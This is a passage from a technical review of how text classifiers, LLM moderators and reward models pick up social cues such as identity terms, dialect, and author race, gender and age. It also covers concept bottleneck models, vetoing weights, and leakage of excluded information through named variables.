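Language models can describe the features. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of Reddit posts, had GPT-4.1-mini write three descriptions of each feature and kept the most accurate one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe the features of a reward model. One feature responded to ethical themes such as privacy and respect, which would be hard to capture in a line of code.

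This approach may also find rarer cues. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted odd combinations, such as Croatian text with emoticons, in 0.1 to 1 percent of a collection of 10,000 texts. The autoencoder's features revealed them, but a language model that read the texts in batches of 1,000 did not reliably find them. A cue that occurs in 1 percent of texts would appear in an average of 0.4 texts per UNMASK batch of 40, so GPT-4o would rarely have enough examples to detect a pattern.

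A ranking of features shows only correlations. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, test each feature's effect by switching it off alone and measuring how the predictions change. They average the change over all texts and also over only the texts that contain the feature. The second average matters for dialect because a dialect feature that is active in 2 percent of comments and decides half of those cases changes only 1 percent of all verdicts, which is easy to overlook in the first average.

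With a linear head, the developer can calculate a feature's effect exactly. A feature with activation $a$ and direction $v$ adds $a\,(w \cdot v)$ to the weighted sum, where $w$ is the head's weight vector. This calculation doesn't test the feature's description, which may be wrong. A feature described as "informal spelling" might respond to dialect, typos or both. To find out which, the developer would have to add typos to some comments and dialect spellings to others, and see which changes activate the feature.

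## Which social cues have text classifiers been found to use?

The clearest evidence is about mentions of social groups, such as gay people or Muslims, because researchers can swap one group's name for another without changing the rest of the sentence. A writer's dialect, gender or age is harder to study because it can affect many features of a text at once.

### Groups mentioned in a text

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes toxicity classifiers that gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers had trained the classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in 0.5 percent of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so these figures imply that roughly 58 percent of the comments containing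 "gay" were toxic. For "feminist", which was equally common in toxic comments and overall, the same calculation gives about 10 percent.

Dixon and colleagues tested whether the classifiers used identity terms by inserting the terms into templates, such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", and comparing the error rates for different terms.

The main cause was a lack of harmless comments about racial, religious and gender groups in the training data, rather than wrong labels. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had audited the labels for accuracy before users discovered the problem in its toxicity-scoring service, Perspective API. A second audit found that most training comments with identity terms for these groups were toxic.

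Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tended to be short. The AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later released CivilComments, a dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the identities mentioned.

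Commercial services still had the problem in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They replaced minority terms with majority ones in about 35,000 sentence pairs and compared the hate scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than their counterparts, while sentences with the broader label "LGBTQ+" scored 0.05 higher. But terms for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

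Swapping in terms for Muslims did not have a large effect on Google's service, although Hartmann and colleagues had expected one because the service wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims. They suspect that the service was reacting to related words such as "Islam".

A filter that relies on group names will also miss hateful texts that don't contain them. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective API missed 75 percent of the hateful texts. Word attributions suggest that pleasant words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to some misses, so the pleasantness of words may be another cue. Attributions are weaker evidence than edits to the text, and UNMASK's edits of sentiment words in film reviews had no confirmed effect.

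### Language models as moderators

Perspective API is being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy to each post. These models also flag harmless comments, and offensive words explain only some of the mistakes. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." However, GPT-4o was more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive term, and harmless comments without one are far more common (about 20 to 1 in one of the datasets).

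Wang and colleagues asked three models to imagine who had written each wrongly flagged comment and in what situation. The imagined scenarios brought in politics, and women more than men, but slightly played down race. The result for race is surprising if, as *When to Invoke* (2026) describes, language models tend to be especially sensitive to mentions of minorities. One possible explanation is that models avoid mentioning race in a story even if it affects their verdicts. The scenarios show only what a model associates with a comment. In a separate test, however, adding a short prefix about a topic changed how often the models flagged harmless comments, so they do use topic to some extent.

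Slurs that a community has reclaimed are a harder case, because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. For the n-word, it was close to zero or negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

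These low figures may partly reflect missing information. The annotators were asked to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. For some moderation systems, Chance and Chang also counted any verdict of "unsafe" as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although a post can use a slur in a reclaimed sense and still be unsafe for another reason.

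### The writer's dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers widely used to train hate-speech classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the word model by Blodgett and colleagues. The estimated probability of African-American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. Classifiers trained on these tweets made very different numbers of mistakes in the two dialects:

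| Mistake | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier calls a non-offensive tweet offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second classifier calls a non-abusive tweet abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African-American English overall, with 94.3 percent right compared with 87.5, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in the dialect. Because it made mistakes on only 5.7 percent of all test tweets in the dialect, at most 12 percent of those tweets can have been non-offensive.

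Sampling probably contributed to this shortage, because the collection started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. Sap and colleagues showed that the labels contributed too, in an experiment on 1,351 tweets. They told some crowdworkers which dialect a tweet was probably in, asked others to consider the author's likely race, and gave a third group neither instruction. Workers rated whether each tweet could offend anyone (0 for no, 0.5 for maybe, 1 for yes). For tweets in African-American English, the average rating was 0.55 in the third group and 0.44 in each of the other two.

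Some labels therefore depended on what the workers knew about the writer. The new labels may not be the right ones, because workers who are told about race may try not to seem prejudiced. The experiment didn't test whether a classifier trained on the new labels would treat the dialects more equally.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found that classifiers trained on five sets of tweets all flagged African-American English at substantially higher rates.

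Neither study isolates dialect from everything that goes with it. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent. In African-American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't an insult. But the edit changes the dialect and also adds a word that is rude in other settings, so a filter that only counts rude words would also score the second sentence higher. Replacing "I don't" with "iont" would be a better test because it changes the dialect without adding a rude word.

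### Dialect in reward models

Reward models help train chatbots by scoring their answers, so a bias in a reward model can spread to the chatbots. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a set of rules to translate all the texts into African-American English and checked whether the models still preferred the better answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were translated too, it preferred the answer that revealed the PIN.

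This drop probably occurs because the models judge content less reliably in the dialect. A fixed penalty for the dialect wouldn't be enough to cause it. Both answers were in the same dialect, so the penalty would have lowered both scores equally and left the choice unchanged. Mire and colleagues found little African-American English in the preference data used for training, which they consider a plausible partial explanation.

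The study compared each model's scores for the same answer in standard English and African-American English to test whether the models penalized the dialect itself. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the results were mixed for 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African-American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

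The human-written texts are an imperfect check because they were mostly tweets, without the prompts that reward models normally receive. But the translations may also have exaggerated the effect. Speakers of the dialect had rated texts from one of the translation tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalises typos would give such an answer a lower score even if it did not penalise the dialect itself.

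*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested both whether models encode dialect and whether they use it, though in different models. In nine language models, a logistic regression could tell from the internal numbers whether a question was in standard or African-American English, with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. The numbers came from the step where the model gives its answer, so information about dialect was still present at that point. The questions came in matched pairs, so topic couldn't reveal the dialect, although spelling and grammar could.

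Yang then gave ten reward models the same correct answer to each question in both dialects. If dialect had no effect, the two scores would be equal. These are the average differences, where a positive number means a higher score with the standard version:

| Type of question | Standard minus African-American English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
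| Planning | −0.14 |

The effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations, and two of the ten models showed no significant difference overall. In one family of models, the difference went from +0.41 to −0.19 after instruction tuning. When Yang scored fragments of text on their own, those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate".

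This pattern is hard to explain as simple prejudice, in the sense of a fixed penalty for the dialect. If rewriting a text into the dialect always shifted its embedding by the same $d$, a linear head with weights $w$ would change the score by $w \cdot d$ whatever the task. For the sign to reverse, the dialect has to affect the embedding differently in different kinds of questions. A model might associate algorithms with formal writing and planning with everyday conversation, but Yang's data aren't enough to confirm this. The averages also combine models with different score scales, so a few models could have a large influence on them.

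It is also unclear how much these differences matter for training. Yang changed the dialect of the question, whereas Mire and colleagues' preference test changed the dialect of the answer. If a question's dialect lowers the scores of all answers equally, their ranking doesn't change. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is more worrying because the models scored worse answers above better ones.

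### The writer's race, gender and age

A classifier can also learn cues to a writer's identity when the text mentions no group. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, tested this with tweets whose authors' race, gender or age group was known or inferred. They built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and equal numbers from two groups of authors. But in one group, four out of five examples were positive, and in the other, four out of five were negative. They trained a small neural network on each set and counted its false positives:

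| Task | Author groups | Mostly positive group | Mostly negative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet happy or sad? | white / black | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| Does it mention another user? | white / black | 48.7% | 16.0% |
| Does it mention another user? | male / female | 23.9% | 12.3% |
| Does it mention another user? | 18–34 / 35 or older | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Is it hate speech? | white / nonwhite | 80.3% | 1.8% |

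A classifier learned to predict whether a tweet mentions another user from data in which most of the men's tweets did. It then wrongly predicted a mention about twice as often for men as for women, although gender has no obvious connection to the task.

Because Liu and colleagues controlled the skew, they could test whether it caused the gap. In the first four settings, the groups' shares of positive predictions were close when the training data were balanced and moved apart as the skew increased. The words that mattered most to the classifier also overlapped more with the words that best predicted the author's group. This is good evidence that the classifiers used something related to the author's identity, though that could be topic rather than style, since men and women may tweet about different things. The study shows that a strong skew can produce this effect, but it does not show how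 common such skews are in ordinary datasets.

Adding examples to balance the data narrowed the gap in positive predictions between black and white authors in some cases. The gap fell from 25 to 3 percentage points for mentions of other users and from 33 to 12 for happy and sad tweets, but it hardly changed for hate speech, going from 58 to 57. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the added tweets contained no language typical of their author's group, so they didn't counteract the cue. Biased labels are another possible explanation.

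### Finding the source of the bias

Borkan and colleagues list three possible sources of bias in toxicity models: who uses a site, who labels the comments and how someone selects the comments to label. The first and third both affect which texts end up in the training data. Pretraining is a further source, because a model may represent some groups' language less well before anyone trains it to classify. Each source calls for a different test and a different remedy:

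| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed selection | Compare the training data with a random sample of the texts the filter will handle | Add texts of the missing kind |
| Biased labels | Have people who know the dialect relabel some texts | Correct the labels |
| Pretrained model | Train on balanced data with corrected labels and see whether the gap remains | Use a different model or change its training |

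Using the wrong remedy can waste effort or make the problem worse. Correcting labels would have done little for Dixon and colleagues, whose training data had too few harmless comments about gay people. Adding texts worked because nearly all of the new ones really were harmless. But if moderators wrongly flag a dialect, adding more comments with their labels can reinforce that error in the classifier.

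Neither remedy is likely to be enough if the pretrained model handles the dialect poorly. In Yang's tests, rewriting reasoning questions in African-American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, more than translating them or adding random typos did. The language models were also worse at predicting the dialect. Their average loss per token (a word or part of a word) was 0.56 higher, so they typically gave the correct next token a probability about 43 percent lower.

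Dialect is also clearly detectable in embeddings, even when they represent the meaning well. Yang compared tweets in African-American English with human-written standard English versions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. For embeddings of length 1, these are distances of about 0.40 and 1.09. The distance between dialect versions of a text was therefore more than a third of the distance between unrelated texts, which is large enough for a linear head to use if dialect happens to predict the label.

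A classifier sometimes needs dialect information to interpret a word correctly, so removing it may not be best. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a model to recognise African-American English alongside five other properties of a text, including offensiveness and lewdness. They reasoned that a model that recognises the dialect can correctly classify "some random-ass bar" as not lewd. Learning to detect dialect generally made the model's performance more equal across dialects and also helped on texts outside African-American English. The dialect labels came from another classifier that was right only about 78 percent of the time, so more accurate labels might have changed the size of the benefit.

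## What changes when a classifier sees only named variables?

As a remedy, Izzidien and colleagues proposed putting a scorer between the text and the linear head. The scorer is a program that rates each text on a fixed list of variables, such as hostility or threat, and the head receives only these ratings. The five fairness factors are one such list. Other lists contain hundreds of word categories, or concepts that a language model generated for the task.

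### From word lists to concept scores

The simplest scorer is a dictionary that sorts words into categories. A well-known one is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), whose 2015 version has 6,548 words in 85 categories, most of them psychological or social. A program counts how many words of a text belong to each category, and the head predicts the label from the counts. Anyone can check the counts by hand, but the program ignores context, so it treats "bright" the same way in "a bright lamp" and "a bright student".

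*SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) keeps 52 of LIWC's categories, leaving out the grammatical ones, and replaces LIWC's word counts with embedding similarity. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a category, then scores a text on that category by the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and the average. As with the five fairness factors, the classifier head can then combine only the chosen directions.

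A concept bottleneck learns its scorer from examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used training images that came with named concepts as well as the answer, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape as well as its species. One model, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image $x$, and another, $f$, predicts the label from the concepts, so the final prediction is $f(g(x))$. Developers can train $f$ on the annotated concepts or on the output of $g$. They can also train both models together to minimise

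$$\text{label error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

If $\lambda$ is small, joint training can improve label prediction by changing what the concept scores mean. In one jointly trained model for grading knee X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones slightly increased the error.

Annotating concepts is expensive, so Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 write the list and do the scoring. Their text bottleneck model repeats these steps 30 times:

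1. A program finds training texts that have similar scores so far but that the current model gets wrong.
2. GPT-4 proposes a concept that would tell them apart, with a question and a set of allowed answers.
3. GPT-4 answers the question for each text, and the program converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1.
4. The program retrains the linear head and keeps the concept if the predictions improve enough.

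For example, two restaurant reviews both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. The three-star review complains about a short menu, so GPT-4 might propose "menu variety" as a variable.

This method needs a call to GPT-4 for every concept in every text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids these calls by comparing embeddings of texts and concepts. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues studied hate speech and replies to it using a list of adjectives chosen by social scientists. They asked Llama 3.1 whether each adjective described a text, and used the probability that its answer began with "yes" as the score.

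### Vetoing a weight

Suppose a toxicity filter has three named variables, each scored from 0 to 1. Training has given hostility a weight of 4, threat a weight of 5 and informality a weight of 2, with a bias of −2.5. The scorer gives "iont trust him" 0.2 for hostility, 0 for threat and 0.9 for informality. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The weighted sum is

$$4 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.9 - 2.5 = 0.1$$

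The filter gives the comment a 52 percent probability of being toxic and flags it, mostly because it is informal. A developer who reads the weights can see this, decide that informality shouldn't count, and set its weight to 0. If the filter used a full embedding, it would have no single weight for informality that the developer could remove.

But training had adjusted the bias and the other weights to work alongside the deleted one, so the developer also needs to retrain the filter. Suppose retraining raises the weight of hostility to 5 and changes the bias to −2:

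| Comment | Hostility | Informality | Original filter | Weight deleted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't trust him" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| "iont trust him" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 52% | 15% | 27% |
| "You're a liar and a fraud" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 73% |

Deleting the weight makes the filter treat both versions of the first sentence alike, but the filter then misses the insult. The retrained filter classifies all three correctly.

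*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a similar effect with pictures of water birds and land birds, where the background usually matches the bird. The named concepts described both birds and backgrounds. Retraining a linear bottleneck on the bird concepts alone raised its worst-group accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Deleting the background weights without retraining raised accuracy on land birds over water by as much as 40 points but lowered it on water birds over water by 53 points.

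### The cost in accuracy

SenteCon gives the cleanest estimate of what the restriction costs, because Lin and Morency compared it with a linear head on the full embedding from the same model, MPNet. These are the percentages of correct predictions with LIWC's categories:

| Inputs to the head | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews | Emotions in lines from *Friends* |
|---|---|---|---|
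| Word counts | 67.8 | 76.7 | 46.5 |
| SenteCon scores | 86.5 | 84.2 | 47.7 |
| Full embedding | 89.5 | 89.2 | 58.9 |
| SenteCon scores, fine-tuned MPNet | 93.4 | 95.1 | 57.2 |
| Full embedding, fine-tuned MPNet | 93.4 | 95.1 | 59.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the restriction lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. For emotions, classifiers using word counts or SenteCon scores were slightly less accurate than always guessing the most common emotion, which would be right 48.1 percent of the time.

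Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the drop in performance, but Lin and Morency's description of this as interpretability without any loss of performance seems too generous. They had six people rate how strongly each of 100 lines from *Friends* expressed each category. Before fine-tuning, SenteCon's scores agreed with these ratings much better than the word counts did, but after fine-tuning they agreed much less well than the word counts. Lin and Morency say the reason isn't obvious, but fine-tuning likely moved whatever predicted the label into the category scores, whether or not it related to the categories. The algorithm could then still select a dimension, but at an earlier stage, when the category scores are computed.

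On five hate speech datasets, the adjective scores reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for all categories) of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned transformer. Most of the gap came from one dataset, which required sorting replies to hate speech into types such as facts, questions and humour. On that dataset, the adjective scores reached 0.630 and the transformer 0.746. The adjective scores did slightly better than the transformer on two of the other datasets.

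These figures may understate the loss in performance, because the scorer, Llama, had 8 billion parameters and the transformer had only about 560 million. A fairer test would train a classification head on Llama's internal activations. The comparison between text bottleneck models and BERT is also uneven. The bottleneck models were right 89.6 percent of the time on three sentiment datasets, compared with 79.1 percent for BERT, but they used GPT-4 for scoring, and BERT had only about 250 training examples per dataset.

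The text bottleneck scored 0.4 points below a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentiment, 14 points below on sorting patents and 19.5 points below on detecting fake news. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment is easier to break down into separate judgments. The median correlation between GPT-4's concept scores and people's was also lower for news (0.32) than for restaurant reviews (0.81). For one news concept, "fact checking", GPT-4's output included the claim that a text could be fact-checked, although the model had no access to outside sources.

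*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) reduced hospital admission notes to a language model's answers to 50 fixed questions. Smaller models then used the answers to predict which intensive-care patients would die. The best AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.882 for models trained on the full notes. When a different language model wrote the questions and answers, the figures were 0.860 and 0.889. The question about the patient's age was among the top five in both versions. Age is a social dimension but also medically relevant, so a developer has to decide whether to include it.

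### Fewer rules and readable rules

Restricting a classifier to named variables lowers its accuracy, but it might also reduce the number of rules the classifier can learn, let people read the rule it has learned, and make that rule the intended one. Discussions of interpretable classifiers often treat these three benefits as one, but a classifier can have any of them without the others.

Named variables rule out many labellings only if the list is short compared with the number of training texts. By Cover's formula, a head with SenteCon's 52 scores and an intercept can fit fewer than one in 100 billion of the possible labellings of 200 texts. But Lin and Morency also tested SenteCon with Empath, a dictionary of 194 categories. A head with 194 scores and an intercept can fit nearly every labelling of 200 texts, so it is hardly more restricted there than a head on a full embedding. These counts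 assume the scorer stays fixed. If developers fine-tune it on the labels, the classifier as a whole can learn many more rules.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable variables help people by asking 363 participants to judge whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as "time pressure". When the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts judged 68 percent of emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the prediction. This difference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and the two groups' overall accuracy (83 and 81 percent) did not differ significantly.

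The participants checked single predictions, so the study doesn't establish whether a developer who reads the weights would notice a bad rule. Noticing one also depends on whether the variables measure what their names suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers whose concept labels came from AI models instead of people. Many classified images correctly from poor concept scores, and classification accuracy was not strongly correlated with the quality of the concepts. A developer therefore can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its variables are named correctly. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), which uses a language model to write and score features of texts, recommends testing the accuracy of the scores separately.

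### Is it the intended rule?

The most direct test on text comes from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), which started with a logistic regression on word counts. Trained on film reviews, the model treated "spielberg" as a sign of a positive review and gave "seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, a larger negative weight than "failure".

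Wang and Culotta looked for spurious words automatically by comparing each sentence containing a strongly weighted word with the most similar context that lacked the word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and "it's rare to see a movie that" was negative, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive, so the name probably doesn't matter. They used these comparisons, along with words that people had marked as spurious or genuine, to train a second classifier to estimate how likely each word was to be spurious. They then removed words, starting with those most likely to be spurious.

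Removing the spurious words raised the AUC by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 points for book reviews on sentences where those words suggested the wrong label. It lowered the AUC by about 20 points on sentences where they suggested the right label. The second group was larger, so overall performance fell. A developer who looked only at ordinary test scores would therefore have kept the spurious words.

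Accuracy on the texts that misled the classifier also rose, by up to 20 points for toxic comments and 30 points for toxic tweets, but this is weaker evidence. These texts were all non-toxic, so any change that made the classifier flag fewer texts as toxic would have raised accuracy on them.

Wang and Culotta also tried a fixed list of about 7,800 positive and negative words, which is closer to choosing variables in advance. It scored about 5 to 20 points lower than their own selection. The list lacked words that mattered in particular datasets, such as "typo" in reviews of e-books, and toxicity isn't the same as negative sentiment. The gains on misled texts therefore seem to come more from identifying the misleading words in each dataset than from restricting the variables.

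Few researchers have compared restricted and free classifiers on mismatched examples since then, and the recent comparisons use images. In an early image test, Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of scenery in training, then shuffled the scenery for the test. The free model misclassified 63 percent of the test images, while the concept bottlenecks misclassified 48 to 50 percent. The bottlenecks relied less on scenery because several species share a concept such as a black wing, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds.

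However, the bottlenecks also learned from annotations of 112 attributes, which the free model never saw. The shuffled-background results don't include a free model trained on the same annotations, so part of the benefit may come from the extra information. Koh and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary set of concepts wouldn't necessarily make a model more robust. For a toxicity filter, their explanation suggests training the hostility scorer on texts in which hostility and dialect vary independently. If every hostile example is in the dialect, the scorer could learn the same shortcut as a free classifier.

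*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models on telling odd digits from even ones. The digits were coloured, and the link between colour and answer in training was reversed in the test. Every model learned to rely on colour, including the concept bottlenecks. When the researchers replaced the predicted number with the correct one, the paper's own model reached about 90 percent accuracy. Much of its error had therefore come from the scorer, the part that predicts the number.

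A language model that writes its own list of variables can also include a shortcut. On the natural language inference dataset SNLI, Ludan and colleagues' model used concepts such as "hypothesis truthfulness", which concern only one of the two sentences. Relying on a single sentence is a well-known shortcut in this task. Because the concepts were named, people could see that the model wasn't using the intended rule.

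### When the list leaves something out

If a list lacks a variable that matters, the head may give its weight to another variable that correlates with it. Suppose moderators judge comments only by hostility, but the list includes swearing and not hostility. In a linear regression, the weight on swearing becomes

$$b_s + b_h d$$

where $b_s$ and $b_h$ are the weights that swearing and hostility would have if both were on the list, and $d$ is how much hostility rises on average for each unit of swearing. If $b_s$ is 0, $b_h$ is 2 and $d$ is 0.6, swearing gets a weight of 1.2 although the moderators ignore it. The filter would then be more likely to flag "I saw his ass yesterday" and to miss a politely worded threat. Logistic regression doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it can shift weight in the same way.

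This mistake is hard to notice from the weights, because a positive weight on swearing looks reasonable in a toxicity filter. A developer could look for it by adding variables and checking whether the existing weights change. In this example, adding a hostility score would bring the weight on swearing back to 0.

Some methods extend the list automatically. Ludan and colleagues look for texts with similar scores and different labels, and Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to keep adding important concepts until the list is complete. Another option is to give the head the text's embedding as well as the named scores. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues combined their adjectives with a fine-tuned transformer, macro-F1 on the types of replies to hate speech rose from 0.630 to 0.714, which suggests that the adjectives had missed something important for that task. But the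 head can then use unintended cues in the embedding, which the restriction was supposed to prevent. A veto also becomes less reliable, since the head may still get the vetoed information from the embedding.

Extending the list automatically has a different risk, because the program selects new concepts by how well they help predict the labels. Suppose moderators have wrongly flagged many friendly comments in a dialect. These comments have the same hostility scores as friendly comments in the standard language but different labels, so a concept that separates the two groups would improve the predictions. "Informal tone" would separate them well, and the program would add it to the list unless a person rejected it.

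## Can an excluded dimension return through the named variables?

A filter can still depend on dialect after a developer rejects "informal tone" and keeps dialect off the list of permitted variables. This happens if a score contains more information than its name suggests, if a permitted variable predicts dialect, or if dialect affects how the scorer rates something else. Leaving an important variable off the list makes this dependence more likely, because dialect can then help predict the label.

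### Extra information in a score

Leakage is information that a concept score carries beyond the concept in its name. Suppose a filter gets two hostility scores from slightly different scorers. Let $c$ be 1 for a hostile comment and 0 for a friendly one, and let $z$ be 1 if the comment is in the dialect. One scorer returns $c + 0.05z$ and the other returns $c$:

| Comment | $c + 0.05z$ | $c$ | 20 × difference |
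|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, standard language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly, dialect | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Hostile, standard language | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile, dialect | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

A linear head with weights of 20 and −20 on the two scores recovers the dialect exactly. Both scores separate hostile from friendly comments perfectly, so testing their accuracy wouldn't reveal that they also carry dialect information. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes that information.

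Real scores are noisier. If each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and half of the comments were in the dialect, the difference would identify the dialect only about 64 percent of the time. The usual penalty on large weights also discourages weights like 20 and −20. But a long list can contain many near-duplicates, and a head can combine the small differences between them. In the fairness study, the five SBERT scores were nearly identical, but reducing them to one component discarded their differences.

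Researchers disagree about whether rounding is enough. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues, which found that leakage was weaker but still present when every score was 0 or 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) holds that such scores cannot leak if developers also train the scorer and the head separately. Separate training stops the label from influencing the scores, but the scorer's mistakes may still correlate with dialect. If hostility is a matter of degree, an extra 0.05 for dialect can raise a comment's score from 0.48 to 0.53, which rounds to 1. Rounding therefore enlarges the dialect signal in borderline cases, although it removes it from clear ones.

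### Why a bottleneck lets extra information through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly. If the extra information also helps predict the label, keeping it can lower the training loss.

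Their remedy adds a penalty for variation that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training then minimises

$$\text{label error} + \beta \times \text{concept error} + \gamma \times (\text{score} - \text{target})^2$$

where the last term covers every concept, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the two added terms count. Friendly comments have the same target in both dialects, so any difference between their scores adds to the error. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which would drown out a difference as small as 0.05.

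Almudévar and colleagues tested this on images by leaving some attributes off the concept list. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about an omitted attribute that the scores removed, beyond what the correct concept labels already explained. These are the results for an ordinary bottleneck and for the strongest penalty:

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalty |
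|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the simple scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts predicted it poorly. The ordinary bottleneck was still nearly always right, so most of its accuracy must have come from information that its scores weren't supposed to contain. In Shapes3D, the scores also removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, but even the weakest penalty eliminated this effect.

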